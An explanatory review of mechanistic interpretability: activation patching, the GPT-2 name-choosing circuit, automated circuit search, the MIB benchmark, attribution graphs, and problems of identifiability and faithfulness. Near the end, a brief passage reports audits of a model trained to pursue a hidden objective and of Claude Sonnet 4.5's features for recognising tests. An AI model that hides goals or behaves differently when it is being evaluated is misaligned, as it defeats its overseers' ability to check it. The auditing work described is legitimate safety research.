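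2. She runs it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The score is −1.
3. She runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one attention head's activation with the saved one. The score rises to 2.

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

Patching different heads could restore shares of the score that add up to more than 100 per cent, so restoring 75 per cent doesn't mean that a head performs 75 per cent of the computation. For example, if an early head detects the repeated name and a later head uses that information, patching either one might restore most of the score.

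Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. This shows whether the behaviour depends on the component, while the first method shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. The results differ if, for example, two heads can each supply "Mary" alone, because restoring either one brings back the full score, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

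Ablation, by contrast, overwrites an activation with zero or an average. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, prefer values from another prompt because the component could have produced them. But the choice of prompt partly determines what the test measures. If that prompt contains a random third name, the test measures how the model tells Mary from that person rather than from John. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the choice of score can also change which components appear most important.

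### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time, and the right name's raw score was 3.56 higher on average.

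A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads carry out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those, and so on. They sorted the heads into seven types:

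| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Name mover | Attends to an earlier name, usually "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token | Marks the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
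| Induction | Uses that mark to find the first "John" again |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if researchers disable the name movers |

The researchers tested these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position had the greater effect.

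The roles of some heads are less certain. Wang and colleagues did not have time for all the checks they wanted on the duplicate token and induction heads, and they only tentatively suggest that the negative heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, as measured by a stated test. Their test kept the circuit and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Those averages preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. With F standing for the average score:

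|F(model) − F(circuit)| = 0.46

This gap is 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. The backup heads show why this matters. When the team removed all the name movers, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. A circuit without those backups would have passed the faithfulness test but failed after the removal. For a set of heads K, the test is:

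incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

The gap stayed small when the team removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. Most of these sets mixed several types of head, and the team could not explain them.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary parts. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make the score depend on that head. Every head then changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original score, though some changed it by little more than that.

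A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit by the first test, with a gap of 0.1. However, removing random sets of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The search for damaging sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

The circuit also suggested how to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. In a control test, an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

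The 87 per cent score comes from a study that covers only attention heads, and the team left every MLP layer working while it tested the circuit. Removing all the MLP layers after the first made GPT-2 unable to do the task, so the circuit depends on calculations that nobody explained. The score also compares only two names, although the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, GPT-2 small completed 79.7 per cent of such sentences correctly.

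### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers automated the search. ACDC, a method from 2023, works backwards through the network and removes each edge if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. *IBCircuit* (2026) compares how well its own method and ACDC recover circuits that people had already found in GPT-2 small. IBCircuit did better on identifying indirect objects, and ACDC did better on choosing a larger number. This comparison treats the published circuits as correct, but the one for indirect objects failed the hardest test in its own paper.

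Testing every edge separately also takes a lot of computation in a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once, using the usual formula of the change in activation times the gradient. It needs the same small number of runs however many edges there are.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose patching an edge raises an activation from 0 to 4, and the score rises by 1 for each unit until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. The true effect is 1, but the estimate is 4 × 1 = 4. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the original and patched values, as integrated gradients does. At activations of 0.4, 1.2, 2, 2.8 and 3.6, the gradients are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2, so the estimate becomes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

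Both methods approximate the effect of patching one edge. But when researchers propose a circuit, they claim that thousands of other edges can be removed together, and the separate effects may not add up to the combined one. Mask-based methods address this by giving every edge an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and training all the strengths together to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. However, these methods need too much memory for larger models.

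### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different scores, so in 2025 Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). For circuits, it defines faithfulness as:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the difference between the raw scores of two answers, and "empty" means the model with every component patched. The calculation is the same as in the patching example. If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

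Faithfulness depends on how many edges a circuit keeps, so MIB tests ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's edges. One of its two summary scores averages the distance between f and 1 over this range, so 0 is best. The table gives that distance for indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
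|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average. It even beat exact patching on Qwen, perhaps because exact patching is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. Mueller and colleagues add that exact patching tests each edge separately, so it can mispredict the effect of changing many edges together.

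The near-zero scores for Llama cover a range of circuit sizes, and half of that range is circuits that keep at least 50 per cent of the edges. A method could recover nothing with 1 per cent of the edges and everything with any more, and still get a near-perfect score of about 0.01. The scores therefore don't show that anyone has found a circuit small enough for a person to read, or understands what its parts do.

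Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so Mueller and colleagues also trained one to use a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked an edge that belonged to the circuit above one that did not. The best variant of EAP-IG scored 0.81, random ranking 0.44 and exact patching 0.28. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) report a median of 0.950 on a larger collection of models with known circuits, using a method first developed to explain networks that process graphs. They call the results preliminary. Circuits built into a network may also be easier to find than those that form in ordinary training.

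A second part of MIB tests whether researchers can locate a step of a calculation. In 17 + 25, for instance, the units add to 12, so a person carries a 1. If researchers have located the carry in the model, copying "no carry" from a different sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. The most successful method produced the expected answer for 65 per cent of such swaps in Llama at its best layer. Across this part of the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary entries of a layer's activations.

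Teams have since competed on MIB. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective strategies for finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen search methods and six kinds of diagnostic test into one software library, which makes it easier to run different methods on the same data.

### When a backup hides the main component

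Backup heads can mislead any method that tests components separately. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares them to a second person throwing a rock at a bottle. If the first rock had missed, the second would have broken the bottle, so by a simple "what if" test, the first throw made no difference.

In GPT-2's circuit for names, patching the name movers as a group lowered the score by only 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74, so a ranking based on these numbers puts the backups first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some later components at their original values during the test so that they can't compensate for the patching. The effect of the name movers then rises to 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups. Since researchers rarely know in advance which components act as backups, the method averages over many random choices of which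 components to hold fixed.

The study also measures how specific a circuit is to its task, because removing a circuit may damage general abilities that many tasks need. If removal eliminated 90 per cent of the performance on names and an average of 30 per cent on other tasks, the circuit's net score would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. On this measure, the team's search method outperformed attribution-based methods and did at least as well as exact patching of each head, across five tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

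### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The methods above look for a circuit that performs a task across many prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a method for explaining a single answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the words of one prompt to the model's next word.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder to replace a model's MLP neurons with features that people can interpret more easily. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

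Substituting these features for the MLP layers produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

That is too inaccurate for explaining individual answers, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add error terms equal to the difference between each MLP layer's real output and its reconstruction. These terms guarantee that the corrected version's output matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Nobody can interpret what the error terms contain.

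Each feature's total input is then a simple sum. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value:

A(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1 to a feature that promotes "Austin". A "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.3, for a total of 1.9.

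Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt without passing through an error term. The replacement score is harder to raise because the errors compound. In a chain of five steps where features supply 90 per cent of the input at each step, only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the influence avoids the error terms.

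Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the nodes and edges with little influence. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent. For a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The researchers then group related features by hand, so the final diagram has only a few boxes.

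### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

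The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it against the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it answer with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before seeing these results.

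Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, which makes some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

Interventions on arithmetic gave mixed results. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that calculated the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph contained no single "carry the one" step. If Llama also uses such parallel estimates, that might help explain why MIB's methods only partly succeeded in finding a carry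 step.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They based this figure on their own judgement, not on a test that another expert could repeat. The published cases come from the successful prompts, and the researchers say that even these cases explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Where the replacement differs from the model

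Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

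The design of the transcoder can cause such differences. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain through similar Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model builds up the signal gradually, the graph leaves that process out.

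A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. But because the method keeps attention fixed, the graph also omits why an attention head attended to "Dallas". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (July 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to add the results to the graphs.

### Newer graphs and larger models

Other groups soon began making attribution graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library for making the graphs. The size of the graphs is still limited in practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, includes only the 7,500 most influential features for each prompt,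 partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

Researchers have also adapted the graphs to new uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts pictures as well as text, and uses human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the base model it came from. Its graphs explain only the differences between the two, not the base model's own calculations.

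*ADAG* builds its graphs from a model's own MLP neurons, as Arora and colleagues did. It leaves the model's forward calculation unchanged and simplifies only the backward calculation that assigns credit. It also groups the units automatically, which Ameisen and colleagues had found no program could do well enough for all their cases.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements, from cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The design allows 360 active features per token across all layers, whereas earlier designs either let the number vary or gave every layer the same number. Training determines how the features are distributed, and the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, receive more. On average, the reconstruction still misses 27 per cent of the variation in the layers' outputs.

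Over 100 prompts, the graphs had an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617. The replacement score means that about 62 per cent of the influence on the model's answer ran from the prompt to the output through features alone, and the other 38 per cent began in error terms. With the same number of features in every layer, the completeness score was 0.894 and the replacement score was 0.577. The team used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and left out those with very easy answers. The scores are calculated with attention taken as given, and do not measure whether anyone can label the features correctly.

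Extending this approach to the largest models would be expensive. The part of the transcoder that writes to later layers grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers makes it about four times as large. Zhuo and colleagues say the cost of training kept them from trying a larger version.

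## When several explanations fit the same network

A faithfulness test checks one circuit at a time, so it doesn't show whether a different circuit would also pass. An explanation is identifiable, a term from statistics, if the available evidence singles it out. If two experts describe different circuits for the same decision, a court needs to know whether one of them made a mistake or the evidence fits both accounts.

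### Two components that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny network with this problem. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two hidden components, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Removing a component means fixing it at 0. If a researcher removes only A, B still carries the input, so the output is the same as before for every input. The same happens if she removes only B. Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but when both are removed, the output is always 0.

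A circuit keeps some of the components and fixes the rest at 0. The table shows how often each possible circuit disagrees with the full network, if X is 0 half the time:

| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ordinary inputs, the circuits containing A alone, B alone, and both components all match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the two single-component circuits, and no general rule can choose between them, because swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged. Forcing each component to 1 shows that the output responds to both, so only the circuit with both is right.

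Neuroscientists have used a similar approach on brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side of a motor area, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Comparing the two results showed that each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

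Finding the right interventions is harder in a large network, where a redundant pathway, such as GPT-2 small's backup heads, may operate only in some contexts.

Redundancy may matter to the person affected only if the components track different facts. Suppose that component A of a lending model responds to missed payments, component B responds to the applicant's postcode, and either is enough for a refusal. If an applicant triggers both, a circuit through either one reproduces the refusal. An explanation based on A alone would wrongly suggest that she would have got the loan if she had paid on time.

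An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from underspecification, in which the evidence is too limited to decide between explanations. For example, lung opacity might always appear with one hospital's markings in a set of chest X-rays.

Underspecification mainly affects methods that make predictions from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can reduce it by restricting the explanations they allow, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit searches, and reducing it requires more targeted interventions.

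### Listing every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), so its output was 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to label each neuron in those 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An average of about 536 different sets of labels fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543.

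A circuit from a similar network helps explain why so many labels fit. Two neurons feed its output neuron, and under one reading, they are never both 0. The output neuron could then mean "not the first" or "the second but not the first", since these labels disagree only when both input neurons are 0. This is underspecification, and forcing both input neurons to 0 might resolve it.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. They tested each match with activation patching. In the first XOR network, both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

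Some of these explanations may differ only in wording. In the second network, two of the formulas that fitted use the same pair of neurons, and one negates the labels in the other ("both inputs are 1" becomes "not both inputs are 1"). Other matches assign the same step to different neurons, so some explanations do conflict, though the totals may overstate how much.

The number of explanations increased quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had only one labelled circuit. In the larger experiments the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network, so the true numbers are higher.

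Many circuits can easily compute XOR correctly because it has only four possible inputs. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A large model that performs many tasks may therefore have fewer rival circuits. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

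### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they rely on faithfulness scores to judge the circuits they find. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much these scores depend on the details of the test. Experimenters must decide, for example, whether to remove whole components or single connections, what values to put in their place, and whether to make the replacement at every word. Seven earlier studies had each made a different set of choices.

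Miller and colleagues retested GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. The circuit had scored 87 per cent in the original test, which overwrote whole attention heads with averages at selected positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues overwrote single connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, so the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. The score fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and also when they overwrote every position. With some combinations of these choices, it fell below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

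Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Suppose a model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 137.5 per cent. The original study had averaged first, which gave lower scores for the real circuit.

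Miller and colleagues also found that the scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. A good average score is therefore weak evidence about one person's case.

They also examined small transformers that other researchers had built from written programs, so the correct algorithm was known. One calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Overwriting this connection with zeros destroys the position information and breaks the model, but overwriting it with values from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under the first test but not the second. Once the search used the same kind of replacement values as the test, all three automated methods they tried found the correct circuit.

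This suggests that the choice of ablation partly determines what is being tested. Overwriting activations with zeros can test both how GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next and how it picks the name, while overwriting them with averages from similar sentences tests only how it picks the name. Two experts could therefore report different scores for the same circuit without either making a mistake, as long as each states what the score measures.

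### Circuits that change between runs

An expert who repeats a circuit search with slightly different data may also get a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used three tasks: choosing a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a later year than the one given. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

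J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

The average was 0.561. Two 20-edge circuits with that score would share about 14 edges. Rewording the prompts caused less variation, with an average of 0.799.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For the task about years, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 edges in Llama, and another produced one of 28. The two shared only three edges, giving an index of 0.086. Yet they were about equally accurate, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts.

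Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, the exact effect of each edge varied across prompts, and the spread was often about half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with the usual gradient approximation, the spread was often larger than the average.

Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. In one version of Llama, every circuit for choosing a name had at most 12 edges and gave a different output from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Differences between circuits are less troubling when the circuits explain the model poorly. Méloux and colleagues themselves say that unstable results do not prove that an explanation is unidentifiable, because more data or better approximations might remove some of the variation.

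### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Some saliency maps barely change when researchers randomize a network's weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same kind of test to probes. The method is to repeat the whole analysis on many randomized copies of the network and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

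If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

In one experiment, researchers used probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, which predicted parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

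Probes can succeed on random networks because the words themselves carry a lot of information. A random network scrambles "wonderful" in a consistent way, so a probe can still learn that the scrambled version tends to appear in positive reviews. The result for film reviews therefore shows that a probe's success is poor evidence that the network computed the sentiment, although BERT may still use sentiment.

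A third experiment found evidence of learning. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They captured about 45 per cent of the variation from the model's initial representation of the place names alone. The figure fell to about 38 per cent after this representation passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers.

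In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated each feature.

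In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for the larger models. In a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell close to chance.

The descriptions of features in random models may well have been accurate. Those features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would. The score measures whether a description fits a feature, but not whether the feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and comparing them with features from random models.

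### Different circuits, one computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer a less pessimistic interpretation of these results than the view that circuits are mostly products of the search. They studied a simple copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C" and should continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They ran each search three times on five Pythia models, with four levels of frequency and a mixed control, and collected 75 circuits.

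The models seem to copy rare and common tokens in similar ways, even though the circuits for them had different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency level also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency levels were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations taken from a run on rare tokens also worked in a run on common ones, and vice versa.

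To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore it and give a memorised answer. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests detected differences in both edges and computations.

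Two experts may find different circuits in the same network and still agree about what it does. Some edges can substitute for each other, and small differences in the data can change which ones the search selects. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also warn against the common shortcut of testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components left in place. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the chosen edges.

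The finding may not hold when the question takes a different form. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task. A circuit found on one variant remained faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested, which suggests that the model sometimes uses different mechanisms for different variants. Two circuits with different edges may therefore reflect the same mechanism or different ones, and researchers have to test each circuit on the other's inputs to find out.

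*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a stronger form of redundancy, in which several circuits that share almost no edges can each perform the same task. Such circuits may have no shared core to report.

The explanation also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, were similar from one example of a task to the next. But removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example. An explanation built from large components may therefore be easy to reproduce but reveal little about the network's decision.

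Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and look for the level of description that stays stable. An explanation doesn't have to be a circuit. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s explained some networks as machines that move between a small number of states.

### Does the programme need one true explanation?

Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that better methods will eventually find it. They take rival circuits as a sign that the evidence is incomplete. The two-component network partly supports this view, because the right interventions singled out one circuit.

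On a pragmatic view, explanations are simplified models, and researchers should judge them by how well they help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Physicists use whichever suits the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but argues that realists also need identifiability, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several. It adds that usefulness is not enough without proper controls, because an explanation of a random network can also do well on a practical test. Pragmatists also have to say which predictions matter. In the lending example, the circuits through missed payments and postcode both predict the refusal, but they predict different outcomes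 had the applicant paid on time.

Others doubt that the programme can succeed in large models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind. In their view, a description of the mechanisms short enough for a person to understand might leave out too much to be accurate. They favoured studying patterns across the whole network first.

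Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the opposite that year in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He considered it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how very powerful AI systems work, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also noted that AI cannot be used for some purposes, such as mortgage assessment, because its workings are opaque and the law requires explanations.

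Work on identifiability supports part of the sceptics' case. Small networks had more rival explanations as they grew larger, and circuits varied more in Llama than in GPT-2. But researchers have found stable descriptions of narrow behaviours, such as copying, so the evidence is stronger against a complete account of a large model than against partial ones.

Safety audits can use partial explanations. Lan and colleagues list auditing among the practical applications of interpretability, along with steering models and detecting false statements that models make up. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders alongside other methods such as searching the training data and questioning the model. Later that year, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal features related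 to recognising that it was being tested, and found that suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often.

In audits like these, an investigator can treat a feature as a lead to be confirmed with other evidence. A misleading feature wastes time, but the investigator can still reach the right conclusion. But an expert who gives a circuit as the reason for a decision has to rule out the rival circuits first.

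### Controls, error estimates and audit guidelines

Researchers have proposed several ways to make explanations more reliable, including comparing results with a null model, a version of the network without the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using a network with completely random weights, one with a single randomized block of layers, or one that is only partly trained, depending on what researchers want to rule out. Many of these checks take little compute because they don't require training a new network.

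A second proposal is to report uncertainty, as clinical trials do. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling the circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and the average in their experiments, 0.561, was well below it. Researchers should also disclose whether a circuit appears only with certain settings.

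These checks would not have solved the problem of the two components. Every run on ordinary inputs gives the same perfect scores, so resampling would reveal no uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers who can't separate several explanations report all of them. For that network, they would report that either pathway is sufficient.

The paper also recommends preregistration, which psychologists adopted after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results, so they can't choose the test that gives the best score. This would suit circuit research, where changing the ablation can move a score from below zero to above 100 per cent. Exploratory work would be exempt, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses.

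Hu and colleagues add that researchers should work out what they would expect to see if a component had its supposed role, then design interventions to test it, because the effect of an ablation alone can mislead. In zebra finches, for instance, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other parts of the brain, so the disrupted singing does not reveal the region's own function.

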